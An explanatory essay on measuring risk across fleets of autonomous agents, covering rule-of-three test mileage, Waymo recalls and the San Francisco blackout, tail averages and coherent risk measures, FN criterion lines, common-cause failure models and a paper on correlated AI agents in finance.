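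In the fleet with 100 dangerous agents, the yearly counts have a variance of 2. Chance accounts for 1 of that, because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and real differences between agents account for the other 1. A gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 has a = b = 1, so an agent with six incidents in its first year has an estimated rate of (1 + 6) / (1 + 1) = 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.5. If it had 60 incidents in ten years, the estimate would be 61/11, or 5.5, because ten years of data are more reliable than one. If the counts varied no more than expected by chance, the estimate would be 1 for every agent, including the one with six incidents.

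The gamma distribution assumes that risk varies smoothly across the fleet. An analyst who knew that this fleet had two distinct groups would conclude that an agent with six incidents almost certainly belonged to the dangerous group, and would estimate that agent's rate at about 4.

### How many miles one car needs

Even a clean record says little about an agent if it is short. If the chance of an incident in any mile is p, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit for p is the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

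(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the same formula to estimate how much test driving would be enough to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate was no higher would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving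 alone before selling the cars.

Waymo's fleet has since driven almost 275 million miles, which would take a single car more than 1,250 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph. Injury crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes less driving. One car would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its rate was below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. That would take more than three and a half years at the same pace.

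A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, objects that RAND's framing ignores everything known about a car except its accident-free miles. Nobody would build a vehicle without taking many precautions, the contributor argues, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Shrinkage applies similar reasoning to a single car by starting from the fleet's record, but the car's own miles then add very little.

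Each Waymo car has driven too little for its crash record to show whether it is less safe than the others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covered 3,871 Waymo cars in mid-2026. Dividing the 271.3 million miles Waymo reported among them gives about 70,000 miles each, or 0.047 injury crashes per car at the fleet's average rate. If all the cars were equally safe and had driven equally far, about 3,690 would have no injury crashes, 174 would have one, and four would have two or more. Those four would have rates at least 43 times the fleet average by chance. For a car with no injury crashes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 43 per million miles, which is 64 times the average.

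Suppose instead that a tenth of the cars were six times as dangerous as the rest. About eight cars would then have two or more injury crashes, and six of those would be dangerous. But if all the cars were equally safe, eight or more would still have two or more injury crashes about 6% of the time, and more often if some had driven much further than others. Mileage is probably very uneven, since Waymo confirmed passing 2,000 cars only in September 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Withdrawing all eight cars would leave about 380 dangerous ones on the road.

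Outsiders can use the vehicle codes in the federal crash data to count repeat crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to those data, also lists the car's odometer reading at the time of each crash. But cars that have never crashed don't appear in the data, so their mileage is unknown.

### Situations, places and software versions

Pooling data by situation or software version works better when all the cars run the same program. Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 3.9 million a week. A new version running on the whole fleet would drive as many miles in a week as 56 average cars had driven in their entire service. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would average about ten in four weeks. If a new version doubled the rate, there would be about 21, enough to distinguish the increase from chance most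 of the time.

Waymo's recent recalls follow the same pattern. In one from December 2025, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before it had retracted its stop arm, because the software wrongly concluded that they were in the way of a bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's engineers identified it after noticing more of these events across the fleet. All 3,067 cars had the fault, so replacing individual cars would not have fixed it.

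In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers all 3,791 cars then in the fleet. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. The worst risk came from a combination of weather and road, which this car happened to encounter.

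Freeway construction zones caused clusters of incidents. Five times on 19 April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into work zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA lists the defect as present in 100% of the cars. Waymo finished updating the software in June, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Two new recalls, one for those incidents and one for cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, each applied to all 4,488 cars. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that California had already barred Waymo from its freeways.

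None of the school bus or closed-lane incidents that autumn involved a collision, so even a perfect ranking of cars by injury crashes would not have revealed either problem.

Cars with the same software can carry different risks if they drive in different places. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) proposes estimating the failure rate in each driving condition from the whole fleet's data, then weighting those rates by each car's own mix of driving. In the earlier invented example of Simpson's paradox, the robotaxi fleet had 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs. A car that did 90% of its driving downtown would have a rate of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, and one that did 90% in the suburbs would have a rate of 1.7.

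Popov suggests that a manufacturer could then warn or recall only the cars whose driving made them too risky. The method depends on assigning each mile to the right condition, and Popov tested it only on made-up figures because the public accident databases he examined lacked the detail it needed. A robotaxi company decides where its cars go, so it has the easier option of changing their routes.

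### Testing for the worst situation

Developers can also look for dangerous situations before a fleet meets them. In mile-based testing, a car drives normally and meets situations as often as they occur on the road. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose difficult situations and test the car in them, usually in simulation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two mathematically and finds that neither is always better.

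The simplest model has one fault, which engineers remove completely if a test reveals it. If the fault causes a failure in a share q of ordinary situations, the expected remaining risk after t random tests is q(1 − q)^t. Scenario-based testing divides situations into categories and runs a set number of tests in each. If category i gets tᵢ tests, each with a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault, the expected remaining risk is q multiplied by the product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ over all categories.

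Suppose there are ten categories and a budget of 1,000 tests, and the fault affects 1% of situations in one category. Scenario-based testing with an equal split runs 100 tests in that category and has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the category makes up 1% of real driving, random testing runs only about ten tests in it, and the chance is just under 10%. If the category makes up half of real driving, the chance with random testing is 99%. Selecting scenarios is therefore most useful for faults in rare situations, provided the engineers have thought of the right category.

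Finding more faults doesn't always make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Fixing one would make almost no difference to a single machine. But if 3,871 copies with the same fault ran continuously, one of them would fail about every 1.3 years.

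Testing many scenarios also isn't enough to estimate the remaining risk, which depends on the failure rate in each category of scenario and how often that category occurs in real driving. A simulator can get the failure rate wrong. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues start with 17 near misses in 500 road tests, which alone give a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 5.0%. When they add 50,000 simulated tests and allow for a simulator error of two percentage points, they get a 90% interval of 0.7% to 5.0%, which is wider despite the lower confidence level. The extra simulation would help only if they could show that the simulator was more accurate.

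Near misses can also help to estimate the risk of crashes that haven't happened yet. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, turns this measure into a crash estimate. Analysts take the encounters below a chosen threshold, fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to them, and extend it to zero seconds, which represents a crash. With a threshold of u seconds, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is

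(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the curve and ξ sets how quickly its tail fades.

This method needs no crash records, and near misses are common enough to compare junctions or software versions quickly. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used sensor data from autonomous vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

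However, the estimate can be very sensitive to ξ. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.3, 1.7% of near misses become crashes if ξ is 0.1, but only 0.1% do if ξ is −0.1. At −0.2, the formula gives a crash probability of zero. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. That is reasonable for cars that brake slightly too late, but a car that drives into floodwater may have had no near misses with other vehicles beforehand.

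### When individual machines differ

Ranking agents is easier to justify for physical machines than for copies of a program. Two cars with the same software can have different brakes, tyres and sensors, and a badly aligned camera might make one car dangerous in situations that the rest of the fleet handles well. The fleet's average crash rate would hardly change, and testing the software wouldn't reveal the problem.

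Crashes are still too rare to be used to identify such a car, but maintenance checks and more common events, such as hard braking, can help. Suppose each car brakes hard once every 100 miles on average, or 700 times in 70,000 miles. Chance would typically make a car's count differ from the average by about 4%, and even the highest count among 3,871 identical cars would be only about 14% above the average. A car 30% above the average would deserve an inspection if its routes didn't explain the difference.

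## What do quantiles, tail averages and full distributions add?

Inspecting cars one at a time can find a badly aligned camera, but it can't show how many incidents the whole fleet might have in a bad year. That depends on the distribution of L, the fleet's total number of incidents in a year. Quantiles and tail averages describe the high end of this distribution, and an exceedance curve shows all of it.

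### Bad years in the three fleets

The 99% quantile of L is the smallest number of incidents that at least 99% of years do not exceed. Fleet A, with 1,000 independent agents at 0.1% each, has at most three incidents in 98.1% of years and at most four in 99.6%, so its quantile is 4. Fleet B, with ten independent agents at 10% each, has at most three in 98.7% of years and at most four in 99.8%, so its quantile is also 4. Fleet C, whose agents all fail together in one year out of a thousand, has no incidents in 99.9% of years, so its quantile is 0. Judged by this quantile, Fleet C looks the safest, although it is the most likely to lose all its agents in one year.

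A quantile doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond it. Fleet C's quantile would still be 0 if the fleet had a million agents. Raising the level doesn't help until it passes 99.9%, when the quantile jumps from 0 to 1,000.

The tail average at level u, written T(u), is the average of all the quantiles above u, so it reflects how severe the worst years are. For fleet A, the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.36% with five or more incidents, which average 5.2, and 0.64% with four. The tail average is therefore 0.36 × 5.2 + 0.64 × 4, or about 4.4. For fleet B it is about 4.2. For fleet C, the worst 1% consists of the 0.1% of years with 1,000 incidents and 0.9% with none, so the tail average is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

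Many descriptions define the tail average as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that this works for losses that vary continuously but can fail for losses that move in steps, as incident counts do. Fleet C's 99% quantile is 0, so the simpler definition includes every year and gives the ordinary average of 1. Using only the years above the quantile gives 1,000. Acerbi and Tasche's definition, which the figures of 4.4, 4.2 and 100 follow, averages exactly the worst 1%, including only part of the years at the boundary if necessary. It also changes smoothly with the level, so a regulator who moves from 99% to 99.1% won't get a very different answer.

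Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to calculate the tail average without finding the quantile first:

T(u) = the minimum over s of { s + E[max(L − s, 0)] / (1 − u) }.

This can be read as an operator setting aside enough money for s incidents and paying a penalty for each incident beyond that. At the 99% level, the penalty is 100 times the cost of an incident. For fleet A, the total is 5.3 if s is 3, 4.4 if s is 4 and 5.1 if s is 5. The lowest total is the tail average, and the s that gives it is the quantile. An engineer can optimize s and the fleet's routes in the same calculation, often with linear programming, a standard and fast method. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the approach to loss distributions with jumps.

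### Coherent measures of risk

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. For a risk measure ρ and losses L₁ and L₂, they are:

- Monotonicity: if L₁ is at least as large as L₂ in every scenario, then ρ(L₁) ≥ ρ(L₂).
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂), so combining two sources of loss never produces more risk than the two have separately.
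- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any h above zero, so doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a, so adding a certain loss of a raises the risk by exactly a.

Quantiles are not subadditive, so a group's quantile can exceed the sum of its members' quantiles. Suppose two robots fail independently, each with a 0.9% chance in a year. Each robot has no failure in 99.1% of years, so its 99% quantile is 0 failures. Both robots avoid failure in only 98.2% of years (0.991²), so the pair's 99% quantile is 1. An operator could exploit this by registering each robot as a separate company, because every company would then report a quantile of zero.

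The tail average is 0.9 for each robot and about 1.01 for the pair, well below the sum of 1.8. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the tail average is always subadditive, because the pair's worst 1% of years can't be worse for either robot than that robot's own worst 1%. The simpler definition, the mean of losses at or above the quantile, fails to be subadditive here too, giving 0.009 for each robot and 1.005 for the pair.

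Not everyone accepts subadditivity as a requirement. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that bank mergers can create extra risk. Two robotaxi companies could also create extra risk by merging and moving all their cars to one program. This is a good reason not to infer from subadditivity that a merged fleet is safer. It isn't strictly a counterexample, because subadditivity applies to the sum of the two existing losses, and the new software would change those losses.

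Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues point out in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* that if a merger lets two insurers hold less money in reserve, the risk of losses beyond the reserve can rise. They propose an extra condition for regulators and find that a quantile at a suitable level satisfies it at the lowest cost, as they define it. But their argument is about how much money to hold, and a quantile of zero still describes fleet C's safety poorly.

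### Bad agents and bad years

A report that gives a fleet's "99th percentile risk" could mean either of two things. It could rank the possible years from best to worst, as above, or it could rank the agents by their individual risks. The results are very different:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% quantile across years (incidents) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of years (incidents) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 100 |
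| 99% quantile across agents (yearly risk) | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Mean of the riskiest 1% of agents (yearly risk) | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Fleet C stands out on the tail average across years, and fleet B on the tail average across agents. The quantile across agents doesn't show fleet B's problem because exactly 990 of its 1,000 agents have no risk. If one more agent were dangerous, the quantile would be 10%. A manager deciding which machines to inspect needs the figures across agents, while an insurer who has to pay for a bad year needs the figures across years.

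The numbers can even coincide. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally safe agents averaging one incident each per year, the ten unluckiest would have about 4.4 incidents each. This matches fleet A's tail average because both counts follow almost the same Poisson distribution. But the figure for the ten agents describes their bad luck in an ordinary year with about 1,000 incidents, while fleet A's describes a whole fleet in a year so bad that it comes about once a century.

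### Combining losses before measuring risk

The table compares two ways to measure the agents' total risk at the 99% level. One is to measure each agent's risk and add up the results, and the other is to combine the agents' incidents first and then measure the risk of the total.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the agents' quantiles | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Quantile of the total | 4 | 4 | 0 |
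| Sum of the agents' tail averages | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Tail average of the total | 4.4 | 4.2 | 100 |

Adding the agents' figures can't distinguish fleet A from fleet C, because an agent in one has the same chance of failing as an agent in the other. With tail averages, the sum is correct only if all the agents have their worst years at the same time, as they do in fleet C. For fleet A, the sum overstates the risk by a factor of more than 20. With quantiles, the sum can be too high or too low.

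Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, give a general theory of how to combine losses across a group. They wrote mainly about banks, but Moallemi says in Columbia Business School's *unraveling systemic risk* that the theory works for any system where the collective behaviour of a set of agents matters. They start with a table that has a row for each agent and a column for each scenario. They extend the axioms for a single firm and add one called preference consistency. Under this axiom, if a regulator considers one group's pattern of losses no worse than another's in each scenario, the first group can't be riskier overall.

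They prove that any measure satisfying their axioms has two parts. An aggregation function Λ turns each scenario's losses into one number, and a base risk measure ρ₀ then turns those numbers into one figure for all scenarios:

ρ(X) = ρ₀(Λ(X₁), Λ(X₂), …, Λ(Xₘ)),

where Xₖ is the list of all the agents' losses in scenario k. The tail average of a fleet's total fits this pattern, with Λ as the sum and ρ₀ as the tail average.

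Worst-agent risk violates preference consistency. Suppose two warehouses each have two equally important robots, and exactly one robot in each warehouse fails every year. In the first warehouse it is always the same robot, and in the second a coin toss decides which. Every year is equally bad in both warehouses, so preference consistency requires the same risk for both. But worst-agent risk is 100% in the first and 50% in the second. Any method that first combines the losses within each year will miss a robot that always fails, so a fleet manager needs a separate check for bad agents.

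The choice of Λ matters as much as the choice between a quantile and a tail average. A plain sum lets one agent's gains cancel another's losses. If a robotaxi company had 50 fewer crashes than human drivers in one city and 30 more in another, the sum would be 20 fewer crashes. Chen and colleagues accept this cancelling for an investor who owns the whole portfolio, but not for a regulator who can't use one firm's profits to cover another's losses. Their alternative counts only the losses, which would give 30 extra crashes.

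Both functions treat ten incidents in one agent the same as one incident in each of ten agents. Other functions can account for how the agents interact. For a network of links, such as pipes or roads, Chen and colleagues define Λ as the smallest reduction in total flow that the lost capacity makes unavoidable. In a warehouse, one stalled robot at the only exit could stop all deliveries, while ten stalled in separate aisles might barely slow them.

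Their method can also divide the group's risk among its agents so that no subset is assigned more risk than it would have alone. By symmetry, each agent's share of the tail average is 0.0044 incidents in fleet A and 0.1 in fleet C. An agent's share therefore depends on the rest of the fleet as well as on its own record.

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, compare the whole financial system's quantile when one institution is in distress with its quantile when that institution is in its normal, median state. The difference measures how much of the system's risk is associated with that institution's distress.

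The equivalent for a fleet compares the 99% quantile of total incidents when a given agent fails with the quantile when it doesn't. The quantile rises from 4 to 5 in fleet A, from 3 to 4 in fleet B if the agent is one of the dangerous ones, and from 0 to 1,000 in fleet C. Yet no agent in fleet C makes the others fail, and withdrawing one would still leave 999 to fail together. Adrian and Brunnermeier stress that their measure isn't causal. They describe institutions that are dangerous only "as part of a herd", and point out that 100 institutions acting identically can be as dangerous as one large institution formed by merging them.

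They also found only a weak link between a firm's own quantile and its contribution to the system's, using data up to the end of 2006. This is evidence that firm-by-firm figures miss something. Their forward-looking version for the last quarter of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the risk measured during the 2007–2009 crisis, but most of that risk was not predictable this way.

### Exceedance curves and criterion lines

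An exceedance curve doesn't require choosing a level. For the three fleets' yearly totals, the ranking changes at six incidents. Fleet C has the lowest chance of a year with five or more incidents (0.10%, against 0.36% for fleet A and 0.16% for fleet B), but the highest chance of six or more (0.10%, against 0.06% and 0.01%). Which fleet is safest therefore depends on whether a year with five incidents is tolerable.

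Engineers who assess industrial hazards usually draw the curve for single accidents instead of yearly totals. F(n) is then the number of accidents per year that kill at least n people. To decide whether the risk is tolerable, they compare the curve with a criterion line,

C(n) = K / n^α,

where K is the highest tolerable frequency of fatal accidents and α sets how quickly the limit falls as accidents get larger. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of −α. The system passes if its curve is at or below the line for every n.

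Suppose each incident in the three fleets kills one person, and K is one accident a year. Fleets A and B each have about one single-death accident a year, so F(1) = 1. Fleet C has one 1,000-death accident every thousand years, so F(1,000) = 0.001. If α is 1, all three fleets touch the line. If α is 2, the limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths is one in a million per year, and fleet C exceeds it by a factor of 1,000. Fleets A and B have the same curve, so no line can separate them.

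Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line, or

v = max over n of F(n) / C(n).

A system is just tolerable when v = 1, however far the rest of its curve lies below the line. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows how much the average number of deaths can differ between such systems. With K = 0.01 and α = 1, a system with only one possible size of accident can touch the line with an average of 0.01 deaths a year. Another system's curve might touch the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000. Its average is the sum of F(n) = 0.01/n over that range, which is 0.075 deaths a year. Both systems are just tolerable, but the second kills 7.5 times as many people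 on average.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the inconsistency with an example. One system has 0.1 accidents a year with ten deaths each, and another has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Both are just tolerable if the line is 1/n. Evans and Verlander argue that the two together should then be just tolerable against the sum of their limits, 2/n. But the combined frequency of accidents with at least ten deaths is 0.11, so v = 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55, which is well below the limit. If both systems had accidents 1.5 times as often, each would fail on its own but the pair would pass with v = 0.83, so a company with two such fleets could pass by reporting them as one.

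A regulator might reply that the limit shouldn't double. If a town should face no more than a fixed risk from all the plants around it, the limit for the pair is still 1/n, or 0.1, and the pair fails at 0.11. This is reasonable, but the verdict then depends on which plants count as one system. For robotaxis, someone would have to decide in advance whether the limit applies to a city, a company or all cars running the same program.

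Criterion lines also seldom have to settle a decision alone. The risk consultancy Risktec describes a common scheme with two limits. Above the upper limit, only extraordinary circumstances can justify the risk, and below the lower one, no further reduction is needed. Between them, the operator must reduce the risk unless that is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A cost comparison in this middle band could reveal the difference between Høj's two systems, but the inconsistency remains at the upper limit, where splitting or merging systems can still change the result.

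Evans and Verlander propose minimizing expected disutility, which means giving each accident a weight for how bad it is and averaging over all accidents. The total for several systems is then the sum of their separate results. If the weight is the number of deaths, the three fleets tie. If it is the number of deaths squared, fleet C scores 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000 and the other two each score 1.

This solves the inconsistency, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the usual choices can be extreme. Høj shows that a slope of −2 corresponds to squaring the number of deaths. If one death is valued at 7 million Swiss francs, an accident with 1,000 deaths would count as 7 trillion francs of harm. With a slope of −3 it would count as 7,000 trillion, at least 70 times the world's yearly output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage from large accidents instead of leaving it implicit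 in a slope. That seems the better approach for fleets too, since a city that lost all its robotaxis at once would have problems that 1,000 separate breakdowns wouldn't cause.

### Estimating the tail

All these measures depend on the part of the distribution with the least data. Adrian and Brunnermeier warn that risk seems under control after a run of good years, and that the estimate may rise sharply when something goes wrong. Fleet C has a 99% chance of having no incidents in its first ten years, and a tail average calculated from that record would be 0. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the chance of total failure is below 1% a year. Until then, the record can't rule out a tail average of 1,000, the worst possible value.

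Simulation supplies more years, but even with a perfect simulator, estimating the tail average takes a great many of them. With 1,000 simulated years, the usual estimate is the mean of the worst ten. For fleet C, there is a 37% chance that no year includes the failure, which gives an estimate of 0. There is also a 37% chance of one failure, which gives the correct figure of 100, and an 18% chance of two, which gives 200.

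Running the simulator for longer reduces this error, but it doesn't help if the model leaves out a rare fault. Suppose fleet A's agents fail independently, as before, but also share a fault that disables all 1,000 of them once in 10,000 years on average. The fleet's average rises only from 1 to 1.1 incidents a year, while its tail average rises from 4.4 to about 14. No operator will have the thousands of years of records needed to find such a fault, so the tail average depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about how agents can fail together.

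## What changes when agents fail together?

The average number of failures doesn't depend on whether agents fail together. If each of N agents has a chance p of failing in a year, the expected number of failures is Np, even if one agent's failure makes the others more likely to fail. But failing together can greatly change the spread around that average.

### Correlation and the spread of the count

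Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i fails in the year and 0 if it doesn't. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the fleet's total, L, also includes a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. If every pair has the same correlation r, each covariance is rp(1 − p), and the sum is

Var(L) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.01, the bracket equals 10.99, so the standard deviation is √10.99 ≈ 3.3 times what it would be for independent agents. Nobody could detect such a weak correlation by watching two agents, but its effect adds up over the roughly half a million pairs in a fleet of 1,000.

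By the same formula, adding agents does little to make the fleet's average rate less variable. The average rate of N agents with correlation r varies as much as the average rate of N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent agents. That number is 91 for this fleet and would be only 100 for a million agents with the same correlation.

Confidence intervals for crash rates usually assume that crashes are independent. One example is the interval for Waymo's injury crashes, 79% to 85% below the human benchmark. If the crash counts of each pair of its roughly 3,900 cars had a correlation of 0.001, the interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 76% to 88%. The robotaxis would still look much safer than human drivers, but a comparison between two software versions could easily become inconclusive.

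Fleets with the same correlation between agents' failures can have very different worst years. Two more invented fleets of 1,000 agents each average one incident a year, with a correlation of 0.01. In the first, a shared fault disables every agent about once in 100,000 years, and otherwise the agents fail independently. In the second, conditions raise every agent's risk of failure to 1.1% in one year in eleven on average, and no agent fails in the other years.

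| | Fleet A (independent) | Rare shared fault | Occasional bad years | Fleet C (all fail together) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected incidents per year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 31.6 |
| Chance of at least one incident | 63% | 63% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99% quantile | 4 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of years | 4.4 | 5.4 | 17 | 100 |

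An operator would soon notice the bad years and could hire enough staff to handle 15 or 20 incidents. But the rare shared fault would not appear in the records until it disabled the whole fleet. An analyst therefore needs to know what the agents share as well as how strongly their failures correlate.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers met this problem in machines with backup components. A common-cause failure is a single fault or event that makes many components, or many agents, fail at once. The beta-factor model splits each component's failure probability Q into a share β from causes that disable all the components together and a remainder from causes that affect only that component.

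Suppose a car has two identical brake systems, each of which fails on one demand in 1,000. If they failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million. If β is 10%, the chance that both fail is

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]² = 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so a third identical system would barely help. A backup that works differently, such as a mechanical parking brake, could help much more by lowering β.

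The model also applies to a fleet. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a yearly risk of 0.1%, and β is 10%. Separate failures then cause an average of 0.9 incidents a year. A common failure, which causes 1,000 incidents at once, has a yearly probability of 0.01% and adds 0.1 to the average. Each agent's risk and the average of 1 incident a year are the same as if all failures were separate, but the standard deviation is about 10 instead of 1. When failures are rare, β is also almost exactly the correlation between any two agents' failures.

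The model's main weakness is that it assumes a common cause disables every agent or none. A power cut in one city affects only the cars there, and a fault in one generation of sensors affects only the cars with those sensors. Engineers can assign a separate β to each group of agents that shares a city, a supplier or a software version, but they then have to estimate more parameters from the same few events.

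### Risk that a larger fleet can't dilute

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, applies this reasoning to AI agents that take actions such as moving money. Many of these agents could share a base model, a prompt template or a tool. Nagaraj and Lee examine which part of the agents' risk disappears as their number grows.

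In the basic model, the harm from agent k is

Lₖ = aₖMB + ξₖ.

B is 1 if a common shock occurs, which has probability π, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock, aₖ is the agent's exposure to it, and ξₖ is harm from the agent's own separate failures. The first theorem assumes that the separate failures are independent of one another and of the shock, that they have the same distribution with mean μ and a finite variance, and that average exposure approaches 1 as the fleet grows. It also requires the shock to be rare enough to fit inside the tail, so π can be at most 1 − u. The tail average of harm per agent at level u then approaches

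Mπ / (1 − u) + μ.

The number of agents doesn't appear in this limit. For fleet C, M is 1, π is 0.001 and μ is 0, so the tail average at the 99% level is 0.1 incidents per agent, however many agents there are. Fleet A has no common shock, and its tail average per agent falls towards the mean of 0.001 as the fleet grows. It is 0.0044 with 1,000 agents and about 0.0011 with a million.

Another theorem covers harm that nobody can undo, such as an irreversible payment. Nagaraj and Lee find that the only ways to lower the shared part of this risk are to take the dangerous action out of the agents' reach or to reduce the share of agents exposed to the common shock. Detecting the action afterwards has no effect. This last result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that detection acts only after the harm. A monitor that could hold a payment for an hour before releasing it would count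 as prevention.

Reducing the exposed share also helps less than the theorem might suggest, because the theorem assumes that agents moved off the shared model have no common shocks of their own. Suppose fleet C's operator divided the agents equally among ten unrelated programs, each with its own 0.1% chance of a fault that disables all its copies. A single fault would stop 100 agents instead of 1,000, but faults would come ten times as often, and the tail average at the 99% level would still be 100. It would take 100 programs to lower it to about 15. At the 99.9% level, which covers only the worst year in a thousand, ten programs would lower the tail average from 1,000 to about 105. Whether diversity appears to help therefore depends partly on which tail level the regulator uses.

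Agents can also fail together without sharing any software. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that each pass on a share λ of their peers' average harm. This raises average harm from μ to μ / (1 − λ), so it doubles when λ is 0.5. If λ stays constant, a large fleet without a common shock has more harm on average but no extra tail risk. But if agents rely on one another more under stress, a tail risk appears even when every agent runs a different model. For example, if λ rises from 0.2 in normal conditions to 0.6 under stress, average harm rises from 1.25μ to 2.5μ, and adding agents doesn't reduce the difference.

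No experiment has tested whether AI agents rely on one another more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models copied others less than financial professionals had. The models followed their own private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans. However, instructions to maximise profit made some models start to follow the crowd. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that failures spreading from agent to agent stay contained if each failure causes fewer than one more on average.

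None of these results measures how large the shared risk is in practice. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and leave estimation as an open problem. They also point out that π might not stay constant, because a base model that runs more agents can be a more attractive target for attackers.

### San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes before the company suspended service. If no car was counted twice, that was about half of the 3,067 cars in a nationwide recall ten days earlier.

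People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two themselves. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The blackout made many of them ask for confirmation at about the same time, and the backlog left some waiting in the road. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

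The two accounts are compatible. If each of the 1,500 stalled cars got stuck at one signal, about 18% of the cars' encounters with dark signals ended in a stall. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a milder account, stating that the cars completed their trips and returned to their depot. That is hard to reconcile with 63 manual retrievals.

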